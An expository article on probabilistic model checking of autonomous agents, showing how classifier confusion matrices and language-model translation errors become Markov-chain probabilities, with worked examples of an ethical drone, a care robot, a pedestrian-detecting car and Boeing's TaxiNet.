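# Probabilistic model checking of agents with measured perception and language-model errors

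## Verified agents and the facts they are given

Probabilistic model checking automatically computes how likely a system is to break a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and writes the requirement in a formal logic, and a program then calculates the probability that the system breaks it. Early applications included communication protocols, security and power management, and researchers now also apply the method to robots and other autonomous agents.

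Agents of this kind often have a symbolic core, which chooses actions by explicit rules that a computer can check exhaustively. A separate component supplies the facts that the rules work on, such as a neural network that classifies camera images or a language model that reads messages. This component is sometimes wrong, so an agent with flawless rules can still do the wrong thing. One way to account for these errors is to measure how often the facts are wrong, enter the error rates into a model of the agent as probabilities, and compute how often the whole agent fails. How far anyone should trust the resulting number, especially as a claim about ethical behavior, depends on what the proof about the rules covers.

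### An agent that ranks its options

Many symbolic cores follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are stored entries about the agent and its surroundings, and they may be out of date or false. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. A programmer writes plans that run when the agent has particular goals and beliefs. In an example from *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes it has money but no food, goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten.

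*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. A BDI agent picks the next waypoint, and neural networks do only narrower jobs such as classifying camera images. Software between the two turns sensor data into predicates, which are logical statements with two or a few possible values, such as "there is an obstacle ahead". A language model that produces predicates from text or speech is called a translator here.

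Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster gave an agent of this type an explicit ethical ranking in their 2016 article *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. The mechanism comes from an earlier conference paper by the same four, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Their agent flies an unmanned aircraft. In normal flight it uses prewritten plans that obey the Rules of the Air, which the designers assume are ethical. When no such plan applies, or the available ones have failed, the agent asks a route planner for new options. The planner returns each option with a list of the ethical concerns it risks violating. Each concern has a rank for the current phase of flight, with higher numbers for graver violations.

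The agent then compares options from the top rank down. If the gravest violation of one plan outranks everything the other plan violates, the other plan wins. If they tie at the top, the plan with fewer violations at that rank wins, and if they still tie, the comparison moves down a rank. No number of minor violations can therefore outweigh a single graver one. In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site, and the planner returns three options:

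| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | people (5), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is eliminated because it has a rank-5 violation. The road and the power-line field tie at rank 4, but only the power-line field has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

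To prove that the program really behaves this way, the team used model checking, which explores every state a system can reach and tests a logical formula in each. Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's own program code, so nobody has to trust a hand-made simplification of it. They checked a scenario in which an intruder aircraft keeps approaching head-on, and let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that the checker covered every order in which the avoidance plans might succeed or fail. There were 54 states, and each property took between 21 and 25 seconds. The four properties share one form: whenever the chosen plan violates a given concern, every plan not yet tried violates something at least as grave. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, put the 2016 result in plain words: the agent picks a plan that violates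 a principle only because all the other options are worse. (Strictly, the formulas of the conference paper also allow for ties.)

The conference paper calls this work preliminary and leaves open how it scales. Its planners were also stand-ins, hard-coded for each scenario.

A correct implementation can still carry out bad rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, describe a smart home they had programmed with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which a harm may not be the means to a good. In a fire at night, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see to leave. The designers had given "lights on" a small negative value for the electricity used, so the reasoner counted the lights as a harm used to achieve the rescue and ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the general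 ranking. For the aircraft, they ran the checker over every combination of four landing sites and confirmed that the agent lands on a public road only if there is no empty field.

### When a belief is false

Both checks take the agent's beliefs as given. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explicitly replace the traditional safety property □¬bad (at all future moments, nothing bad happens) with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". The checker feeds the agent every possible combination of incoming perceptions, so the result holds whether the sensor reports are true or false, because the property concerns only what the agent decides once a report has come in.

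The fuel scenario shows that an agent can choose the worst option even when the proof about it is valid. Suppose the planner labels the road as empty when there are people on it. The true list of violations for the road then contains a 5, a 4 and a 2, which is worse than the field with people (5 and 2) and much worse than the power lines, whose gravest violation is a 4. The agent still lands on the road, the worst of its three options. Every formula remains true because each refers to the concerns recorded for the plans, and the record doesn't include people on the road.

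Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They prove that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. These beliefs may be wrong, because the sensors may miss a survivor buried under rubble. The proof extends from the robot's beliefs to the world only if one assumes that the sensors detect people accurately. Under that assumption, either the robot finds the human or the area really is empty. For a neural classifier, the assumption is sometimes false.

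They give two reasons for the restriction to beliefs. The first is that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove what an action will bring about. The second is that people judge one another in a similar way. Those who use all the information available and competently make the safest choice are considered to have behaved safely, even if it turns out badly. The approach distinguishes an agent that knowingly chooses danger from one that does so by mistake, which is useful for assigning blame. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to know how often people will get hurt. The three authors divide the problem into whether the system makes correct choices given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are. They address only the first part, and name uncertainty and probability as the foremost topic for future work.

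This gap was common. Dennis and Fisher surveyed ethical reasoning systems in 2018 and found that the case studies either used very simple methods to turn evidence into logical form or relied on an oracle to supply the facts. The designers of an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons had called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research".

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) was an early attempt to attach a probability to a verified ethical robot. It modeled a robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk into it. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The team proved that the robot's decision component selects an action that leaves a human in the hole only if every other action would do so too. They then exported the program to a probabilistic model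 checker, which computed that the first human never falls in and the second falls in with probability 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human.

The computation found a real flaw that the proof about choices had missed, but the computed figure applies only to the simulated grid. In the physical experiment that the model imitated, small wheeled robots played the humans, and the rescuer saved at least one of the two in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield attribute the difference mainly to their crude simulated environment. The 50% was also a modeling choice that nobody had measured.

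### Markov chains, decision processes and the tools that solve them

The simplest model these tools accept is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a set of states, an initial state, a table of the probabilities of moving between states in one step, and labels that mark states of interest, such as "error". The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. The next state depends only on the present one, so the modeler has to include any history that matters in the state.

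A robot trying to dock with its charger can be modeled with three states: trying, docked and jammed. In this example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, each attempt misses and the robot tries again with probability 0.7, docks with probability 0.2, or jams with probability 0.1. Docked and jammed are final. What is the probability that the robot ever jams?

Write *x* for that probability, starting from "trying". From "jammed" it is 1 and from "docked" it is 0. From "trying" it is the average over the next step:

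*x* = 0.7 · *x* + 0.2 · 0 + 0.1 · 1

So 0.3 · *x* = 0.1, and *x* = 1/3. A larger chain works the same way, with one unknown for each state whose probability is not already known to be 0 or 1. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* describes the general method, which first searches the graph for states that certainly reach the target and states that cannot, then solves linear equations for the rest. With a deadline, the chance of a jam is 0.1 within one attempt, 0.1 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.17 within two, and 0.219 within three, and it approaches 1/3 as more attempts are allowed.

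Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses requirements on such a chain. Its central operator, P, bounds the probability of a set of paths. The formula P<0.01 [F jammed] means that the probability of eventually (F) reaching a jammed state is below 0.01. The docking robot fails this requirement by a wide margin. Other operators cover the next step (X) and one condition holding until another becomes true (U). With a question mark in place of the bound, P=? [F jammed], the tool returns the probability itself.

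Most agents also face choices, or surroundings whose behavior has no known probabilities. A Markov decision process, or MDP, covers both. In each state one or more actions are available, and each action has its own distribution over next states. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate this with a robot on a grid. In one square it can go east or southeast, and going east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it where it was. A strategy is a rule that settles every choice, and it turns the MDP back into a Markov chain.

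A second action for the docking robot, a slow approach, misses with probability 0.88, docks with 0.1 and jams with 0.02. If the robot always goes slowly, the equation becomes *x* = 0.88 · *x* + 0.02, and *x* = 1/6. The query Pmax=? [F jammed] returns 1/3, the highest probability of jamming under any strategy, and Pmin=? [F jammed] returns 1/6, the lowest. A bound such as P<0.2 [F jammed] holds for an MDP only if it holds under every strategy, so it fails here, although a robot that always goes slowly would satisfy it. Checking every strategy is useful when an unpredictable environment makes the choices, because finding the worst case requires no guess about what the environment will do.

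Two widely used programs for these calculations are PRISM and Storm. The PRISM manual describes a small modeling language, in which the first docking robot takes a few lines:

```
dtmc
module docking
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 trying, 1 docked, 2 jammed
  [] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
label "jammed" = s=2;
```

The user supplies this file and a property, and gets back true, false or a number. Storm reads the same language and also accepts models built in Python. It can return the strategy that achieves the best or worst value, according to Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. Their running example, a children's board game about picking fruit before a raven arrives, has 90 states in a reduced version and about 22,500 in full. Such growth is the usual practical obstacle, and *The Probabilistic Model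 Checker Storm* (2020) lists running out of computing resources as one of three possible outcomes of a check.

For large MDPs, the tools mostly repeat the step-by-step calculation that gave 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219 until the values settle, instead of solving the equations exactly. Plain versions of this method can stop too early. Newer variants guarantee an accurate result, but only for the probabilities in the model. If the true chance of a jam is 0.2 per attempt, the result of 1/3 is wrong, and neither PRISM nor Storm can detect the error.

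A BDI agent fits this format quite directly. In *A Stochastically Verifiable Autonomous Control Architecture with Reasoning* (2016), a script generates the PRISM model from the agent's program, with one variable for each belief and one for each plan. Each reasoning cycle takes two steps, first updating the beliefs and then updating the plans according to the beliefs. A perception error can be modelled in the first step as the probability that a belief takes a value that does not match the world.

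### A care robot as the running example

The example from here on is an invented care robot in the home of one elderly resident. Its symbolic core has the rule "if the resident has fallen, call for help". A neural classifier uses camera images to set the predicate "the resident has fallen" to true or false. A language model translates the resident's messages into a second predicate for the rules, which is true if the messages show signs of distress.

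The model checker can easily verify the rule by trying both values of the fall predicate and confirming that the robot calls an ambulance whenever it believes the resident has fallen. But the robot also follows its rule when the resident has fallen in the kitchen and the classifier reports no fall, so it doesn't call and no help comes. If the classifier mistakes stretching on a mat for a fall, the robot calls an ambulance that isn't needed. Both decisions are correct given a false belief. Working out how often each will happen requires facts about the classifier and the resident's life that aren't in the rules.

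People can measure a camera classifier's errors by labelling footage by hand and counting its right and wrong reports in a table called a confusion matrix, whose entries become transition probabilities. A language model's errors in reading messages are harder to measure, because a resident can express distress in endlessly many ways, or hide it, and the model may misread a new phrasing for reasons nobody can list in advance. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can bound these errors without a model of how they arise. Both methods rely on cases collected beforehand, which may not match conditions in the robot's flat, with its own lighting and its own resident.

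## Choosing the property and the errors that matter

Someone has to decide which probability to compute before measuring the care robot's classifier. The rule "if the resident has fallen, call for help" could require the robot to call whenever it believes the resident has fallen, or whenever the resident really has. The proofs described so far establish only the first requirement.

### Beliefs and facts as separate variables

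A model can express both requirements only if it stores the fact and the belief separately. Suppose one step of the model is one check, in which the camera takes an image, the classifier reports and the robot acts. After each check the state contains three true-or-false variables. `fallen` records whether the resident is on the floor, `fallen_est` is the classifier's report, which the robot believes, and `call` records whether the robot calls for help. In PCTL, where G means "at every step" and => means "implies", the requirements are:

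```
P>=1    [ G (fallen_est => call) ]    // given the robot's beliefs
P>=0.99 [ G (fallen => call) ]        // given the facts
```

The belief requirement holds for any classifier, even one that reports at random, whereas the factual requirement depends on the error rates. If a modeler used a single variable for the fact and the belief, the two formulas would be equivalent, and PRISM would compute probability 1 for the factual requirement. The result would look like a guarantee about the resident, but it would assume a perfect classifier.

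Checking both the belief requirement and the factual one is worthwhile because they fail for different reasons. If the belief requirement fails, the rules contain a bug. If only the factual requirement fails, the rules work as the programmer intended, and the fix is a better classifier or rules that tolerate its mistakes.

The factual formula also has a loophole: a robot that calls an ambulance at every check satisfies it perfectly. The opposite direction needs its own formula, P>=0.99 [ G (call => fallen) ], which requires that the robot calls only when there has been a fall. Timing matters too. As written, the robot violates the factual requirement if it misses a fall at a single check, even if it calls a minute later. A more forgiving version allows a short delay:

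```
P>=1 [ G (fallen => P>=0.99 [ F<=3 call ]) ]
```

Whenever the resident is on the floor, the robot must call for help within the next three checks with probability at least 0.99. Suppose the classifier misses a fallen resident in 10% of checks, independently each time, and the resident stays down until help comes. In 10% of falls, the robot then misses the first check and breaks the strict requirement to call immediately. But it misses three checks in a row with probability only 0.1³ = 0.001, so it meets the 0.99 requirement.

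### What an error costs

Now suppose that in 2% of checks the same classifier reports a fall that hasn't happened, and that the robot checks once a minute. The query P=? [ F<=60 (call & !fallen) ] returns the probability of at least one false alarm in an hour without a fall, which is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70. Bringing that probability below 0.01 would require a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 6,000 checks.

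The miss rate is five times the false-alarm rate, yet the misses do much less damage. After a miss, the resident is still on the floor a minute later and the classifier gets another try, whereas a single false report is enough to send an ambulance. This difference comes from the robot's rule. If the robot called only after two positive reports in a row, the same classifier would give very different results:

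| Rule | At least one false alarm in 60 checks | No call within three checks of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Call after one report | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Call after two reports in a row | 0.02 | 0.11 |

All four numbers depend on the assumption that errors at different checks are independent, which is doubtful for images taken a minute apart. A resident who stretches on a mat for ten minutes produces ten similar images, so false alarms come in clusters. With the overall rate fixed at 2%, clustering makes an hour with no false alarms more likely than calculated. But it weakens the two-report rule, and if misses cluster too, three in a row can be much more likely than 0.001.

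### From classifier scores to requirements

Johnson and Kress-Gazit's *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (2011) computes how often a robot with error-prone sensors meets a formal requirement, using controllers that are guaranteed to be correct with perfect sensors. Its algorithms take the sensor's error probabilities as given. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray's *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) obtains those probabilities from a confusion matrix, which classifier developers routinely produce. The method applied here to the care robot originates in that paper.

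Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a sidewalk beside cell 57 that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop earlier. They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes what has to happen along a single run of the system. A checker computes the probability that a run complies. The requirements refer to what is really on the sidewalk, but the controller receives only the classifier's label, which it treats as true. It gets a new label at each step and can change the car's speed by one cell per step. It slows the car to a crawl for an object, speeds it up for an empty sidewalk, and follows a plan to stop at cell 56 for a pedestrian.

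The method uses the confusion matrix and the controller to build one Markov chain for each true state of the sidewalk. The model checker Storm then computes separately how often the car stops when there is a pedestrian and how often it drives on when there isn't. Neither calculation requires knowing how common pedestrians are, but anyone who knows this can combine the two results into one figure.

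In the first matrix Badithela and colleagues tried, which was made up for the simulation, the classifier labels a real pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 has just enough road to stop, so it has to slow down at each of ten steps. During the first nine, the label "object" is as good as "pedestrian", because both make the car brake. At the last step, only "pedestrian" makes it stop. They therefore calculate the probability of stopping as (12/15)⁹ · 10/15 ≈ 0.0895. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it misses that mistaking the pedestrian for an object is harmless in the first nine steps but keeps the car from stopping at the tenth.

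Speed has the opposite effect on the requirement not to stop when there is no pedestrian. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in one step, so a single wrong "pedestrian" label at the wrong moment is enough to stop it. It drives past an object as required with probability 13/15 ≈ 0.867. Faster cars meet the requirement more often because one wrong label can't bring them to a halt.

### Why the highest recall need not be best

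Developers of self-driving cars often try to maximize recall on pedestrians, the share of real pedestrians that the classifier detects. This usually lowers precision, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are right. Badithela and colleagues wrote a confusion matrix as a function of recall and precision, so that they could vary both and recompute how often the car complies. In their matrix, at recall *r* and precision *p*, an object and an empty sidewalk are each mislabeled "pedestrian" with probability *r*(1/*p* − 1)/2.

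The slow car shows the effect most simply, since one label decides whether it stops. With illustrative values in their formula, it behaves as follows:

| Classifier | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on past an object |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.9, precision 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Recall 0.6, precision 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Their own runs, with a top speed of 5, give similar results. Higher recall makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop unnecessarily. They conclude that maximizing either measure cannot satisfy all the requirements. Badithela's later thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, states more directly that maximizing recall on pedestrians might not make the whole system safer.

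That conclusion depends on counting an unnecessary stop as a safety violation, as the three requirements do. Pedestrians themselves fared better with high recall in the experiment. Model checking can't determine how bad an unnecessary stop is compared with a missed pedestrian, because that is a judgment about acceptable risk.

The thesis chapter also runs the calculation backwards, from a requirement on the car to a requirement on the classifier. It samples many possible matrices and fits a straight line below the resulting probabilities. Along that line, raising the detection rate for pedestrians by 0.1 raises the probability of proper behavior around a pedestrian by about 0.16. The same improvement for objects adds only about 0.007 to the probability of proper behavior around an object. For a car one unit from the crosswalk and a target of about 0.89 for pedestrians, the classifier has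 to detect at least 96% of them, while 30% is enough for objects. In this setup, then, recall on pedestrians is by far the most valuable thing to improve, though not at any price. (The bounds rest on sampled matrices, so they are estimates and not proofs.)

Precision is also an awkward input for such a model, because it depends on how common each situation is. The formula above fits the usual definition only if pedestrians, objects and empty sidewalks are equally common. The care robot's classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so its precision is 98% on a test set in which half the images show a fall. If only one check in 10,000 shows a fall, fewer than one alarm in 200 is real. The perception model, which replaces the camera and the network, therefore uses the probability of each report given each true state. Those probabilities don't change merely because falls are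 rarer at home than in the test set.

### Scoring the statement that the rules use

A standard confusion matrix counts objects, but a car approaching a group of pedestrians only has to detect that someone is there. Missing one person out of five doesn't change its decision to stop. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray therefore labeled the rows and columns with logical propositions such as "there is a pedestrian" or "there is a pedestrian and an object". They also made a separate matrix for each range of distances, since detectors do better with nearby objects.

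They tested this on the first 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, with YOLOv3, an object detector pretrained on other images. Within 10 meters, it detected 31 of 158 pedestrians, or 20%. Scored by proposition, it was right in 22 of the 85 cases with only pedestrians, or 26%. The proposition labels also gave higher probabilities that the car met its requirements. Separating the distances roughly doubled these probabilities at low speeds, but they were still only around 20%. The researchers attributed this to using a camera-only detector trained on different data and to the lack of tracking between frames.

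In the thesis chapter, Badithela found that propositions can also be too lenient. If the proposition covers everything within 10 meters, a detector gets full credit for seeing one pedestrian behind the car while it misses another in front. Badithela therefore divided each distance range into patches about as wide as a car and scored the proposition in every patch. For a better detector that uses laser scans, this lowered the share of correct answers within 10 meters, with only pedestrians present, from 72% to 65%. The computed probability that the car behaves properly also fell, to a value between those obtained by counting every object and by the lenient scoring.

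For the care robot, this means scoring the classifier on "the resident has fallen", not on every distinction it can make. If it sorts images into standing, sitting, lying in bed and lying on the floor, confusing standing with sitting doesn't matter because the rules treat them alike, but mistaking lying in bed for lying on the floor sends an ambulance needlessly. If a visitor is also in the room, the score has to be for the resident, or a correct report about the visitor will count as a success.

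### What later work kept

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the center line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the plane's distance from the line and its heading angle. The PRISM model has the variables `cte` and `he` for the true distance and angle, and `cte_est` and `he_est` for the network's estimates. The requirements are written only in terms of the true values, although the controller uses only the estimates. For example, the query `P=? [ F (cte=-1) ]` computes the probability that the plane ever leaves the taxiway, which the model represents as `cte=-1`.

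In this case study too, the controller determines which errors matter. Of 398 test images taken far to the left of the line, the network labeled only 101 (25%) correctly. It labeled another 145 as "left", but the controller steers identically for "left" and "far left". Only the remaining 152 images (38%), which the network labeled as centered, can lead to a different command.

Badithela's thesis chapter describes this study as an extension of the 2021 method, but Păsăreanu and colleagues don't cite the 2021 paper. They build on their own earlier work, which appeared in a journal as Calinescu, Imrie, Mangal and colleagues (2024), *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. The two groups may well have arrived at the idea separately.

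*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) also turns confusion matrices into Markov chains, but uses a separate matrix for each condition, such as bright or dark light. Like the proposition labels, these matrices allow the network's output to describe only part of the true state. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single estimated probabilities with ranges. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also distinguishes fact from belief, defining each run of a system as a pair of trajectories, one of true states and one of estimated states.

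## Building the Markov model from a confusion matrix

Five steps lead from a classifier's confusion matrix to a Markov chain of the whole agent:

1. Divide the true state of the world into a finite number of values, such as "fallen" and "not fallen", or five ranges of distance.
2. Run the classifier on labeled examples of each value and count how often it gives each output.
3. Divide each count by the total of its row, which gives the probability of each output in that true state.
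4. Write each row as a PRISM command that picks the estimate at random with those probabilities.
5. Add the controller, which chooses an action from the estimate alone, and the dynamics, which work out the next true state from the present one and the action.

Write α(*s*, *y*) for the probability that the classifier reports *y* in true state *s*. Let *g*(*y*) be the action that the controller takes on that report, and *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that follows *s* after action *a*. The chain then moves from *s* to *s*′ with this probability:

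P(*s* → *s*′) = the sum of α(*s*, *y*) over every report *y* for which *f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s*′

If two reports lead to the same action, the model adds their probabilities, so mistaking one for the other has no effect on the transitions. The camera and the network enter the model only through α, so a network with billions of parameters yields a chain no larger than a tiny network with the same outputs would.

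### The taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this to TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network. Boeing supplied 11,108 labeled images. The network's outputs are a distance in meters and an angle in degrees, so the team sorted them into bins:

| Distance from center line (`cte`) | Heading angle (`he`) |
|---|---|
| 3: far left, −8.0 to −4.8 m | 1: pointing left, −35° to −11.67° |
| 1: left, −4.8 to −1.6 m | 0: straight, −11.67° to 11.66° |
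| 0: centered, −1.6 to 1.6 m | 2: pointing right, 11.66° to 35° |
| 2: right, 1.6 to 4.8 m | |
| 4: far right, 4.8 to 8.0 m | |

Anything beyond 8 meters or 35 degrees is an error state with the value −1. Boeing chose these limits. Beyond 8 meters the plane has left the taxiway, and beyond 35 degrees it is hard to maneuver.

The counts for the heading angle were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
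|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing the top row by 7,035 gives 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. In PRISM the row becomes one command, which can leave the division to the program:

```
[] he=0 -> 4748/7035:(he_est'=0) + 2139/7035:(he_est'=1) + 148/7035:(he_est'=2);
```

The condition comes before the arrow, and a prime marks a variable's next value. For example, if the plane is actually pointing straight, its estimated heading becomes "straight" with probability 0.675. The five rows for distance work the same way. A counter in the full program makes the parts run in turn, first the two estimates, then the controller, then the dynamics.

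The controller has three actions and follows this table:

| Estimated position | Heading read as straight | Heading read as left | Heading read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered | go straight | turn right | turn left |
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Right or far right | turn left | go straight | turn left |

If a plane pointing straight turns left or right, it moves one bin in that direction and ends up pointing that way. Turning back straightens it within the same bin. If it keeps pointing to one side without turning, it moves one bin further to that side. A plane that already points right and turns right again exceeds 35 degrees.

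The query `P=? [ F (cte=-1) ]` gives the probability that the plane eventually leaves the taxiway, and `P=? [ F (he=-1) ]` gives the probability that it eventually turns too far. With perfect estimates, a plane that starts centered and straight would stay that way forever, and both probabilities would be 0.

### A heading error in two control steps

The published code is small enough to check by hand. Take a plane that starts centered and straight, and ask how likely it is to exceed the heading limit within two control steps. (The code's horizon constant N must then be 3, because the plane moves N − 1 times.)

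In the first step, the network reads the position as centered with probability 0.842, left with 0.010 and right with 0.148. The controller turns right in these cases:

- It reads "centered" and "pointing left": 0.842 · 0.304 = 0.2560.
- It reads "left" and either "straight" or "pointing left": 0.010 · (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.0098.

These add up to 0.2658. A similar sum gives 0.1207 for a left turn, and in the remaining 0.6136 of cases the plane goes straight and stays centered. The plane starts straight, so it cannot break the heading limit on its first step.

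After a right turn the plane is right of the line and points right. A second right turn would break the limit. The controller orders one if the network reads "centered" and "pointing left", with probability 0.339 · 0.107 = 0.0363, or if it reads "left" and anything except "pointing right", with probability 0.001 · (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0005. That makes 0.0368. After a left turn, the corresponding mistake has a probability of only about 0.00004. The answer is therefore:

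0.2658 · 0.0368 + 0.1207 · 0.00004 ≈ 0.0098

One sequence accounts for about 95% of this. The network reads a straight plane as pointing left, the controller corrects to the right, and the network then reads the plane as centered and pointing left when it is right of the line and pointing right. The heading matrix suggests this sequence, because the network reads straight planes as pointing left 30% of the time but as pointing right only 2%. A developer who wants to reduce heading errors would start with the straight planes read as pointing left.

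By the same calculation, the probability of a heading error rises from 0.017 within three steps to about 0.25 within 29 steps (N = 30), and the probability of leaving the taxiway rises from 0.009 to about 0.21. On average, the modeled plane breaks one of the limits after about 46 steps. It would certainly break one if it taxied forever, so the model needs a finite horizon. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short one sufficient because a separate planner sets waypoints and the controller only steers between them.

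The published results include curves over N with confidence intervals, and a second model whose run-time guard rejects suspect images. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to answer a query with N = 30, which is very little time for a system that contains a 24-layer network.

The 0.21 figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real plane leaves the taxiway, because the model shifts the plane by a whole bin in a single turn and all its probabilities assume that the mix of images in operation will match the test set. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the analysis as average-case, not worst-case. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact values, and began retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

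### When one miss leads to the next

Every time the chain passes through a state, PRISM draws a new estimate from the same row of the confusion matrix, regardless of what the network reported a moment earlier. The model therefore treats errors in successive images as independent, given the true state. This assumption fits poorly when a resident has fallen behind the sofa and is still there a minute later, because the two images are almost identical.

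For the care robot, with its miss rate of 10%, independent errors gave a probability of 0.001 for three misses in a row. If the first miss always repeats, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher. Between these extremes, let *r* be the chance that a miss follows a miss. Three misses in a row then have probability 0.1 · *r*²:

| Chance *r* that a miss repeats | Three misses in a row | Calls within three checks with probability 0.99? |
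|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.001 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | no |
| 1 | 0.1 | no |

The robot meets the requirement only if *r* is below about 0.32. The confusion matrix doesn't help to find *r*, because all five robots can have the same miss rate of 10%. With *r* = 0.5, for example, the overall rate stays at 10% if the classifier misses about 5.6% of the time after a correct report. A test set of separately collected images has no information about *r*, so estimating it takes labeled sequences, such as video of a person who stays on the floor for several minutes.

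A Markov chain can represent such errors as long as its state includes the previous report:

```
dtmc
module fall_checks
  last : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 no check yet, 1 detected, 2 missed
  [] last=0 -> 0.9:(last'=1) + 0.1:(last'=2);
  [] last=2 -> 0.5:(last'=1) + 0.5:(last'=2);
  [] last=1 -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F<=3 last=1 ]` returns 0.975, which matches the table. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) used this kind of memory to model a car that brakes for an obstacle. They noted that successive detections are correlated because the weather and the car's position hardly change between images. In their model, the chance of a detection depends on the distance and the recent history of detections, and the car brakes only if at least two of the last three images showed the obstacle. But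 three past yes-or-no reports have eight possible histories, so each distance needs eight rows instead of one, and each row needs its own data.

The effect of gap length depends on how the controller uses the reports. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the sensors of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a two-state Markov chain that switched between seeing and not seeing the vehicle ahead. They could set the detection rate and the average length of the gaps in detection separately. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light at least 30 times for each setting. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Gap length had a much larger effect, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

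Brief errors did reduce safety when a pedestrian crossed the car's path. In this error model, the car detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated a known pedestrian as a new one. The more often this happened, the less safe the car became, because it could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and predict where they were going. The researchers made up all of these error patterns to explore their effects, and didn't measure them on a real sensor.

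Safety engineers have the same problem when they argue that a perception system is good enough. *The missing link* (2021) points out that hazards come from sequences of misperceptions, but the perception component works on single frames, so a safety case needs an explicit formula linking single-frame errors to sequences of errors. The formula can change with conditions. For example, if rain causes a series of errors, the probability of that series is much higher than an estimate based on single-frame error rates alone.

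*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its tracking software loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At an illustrative miss rate of 10%, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses are independent. If each miss is instead followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is about 0.025.

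Persistence can also raise a system's computed probability of success. In the example from Badithela and colleagues, the car stops for a pedestrian with a computed probability of only 0.0895, because it needs a suitable label at ten steps in a row and each step brings a new chance of error. If the classifier's first label lasted for the whole approach, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 0.67. Assuming independence can therefore make a system seem either safer or less safe than it is.

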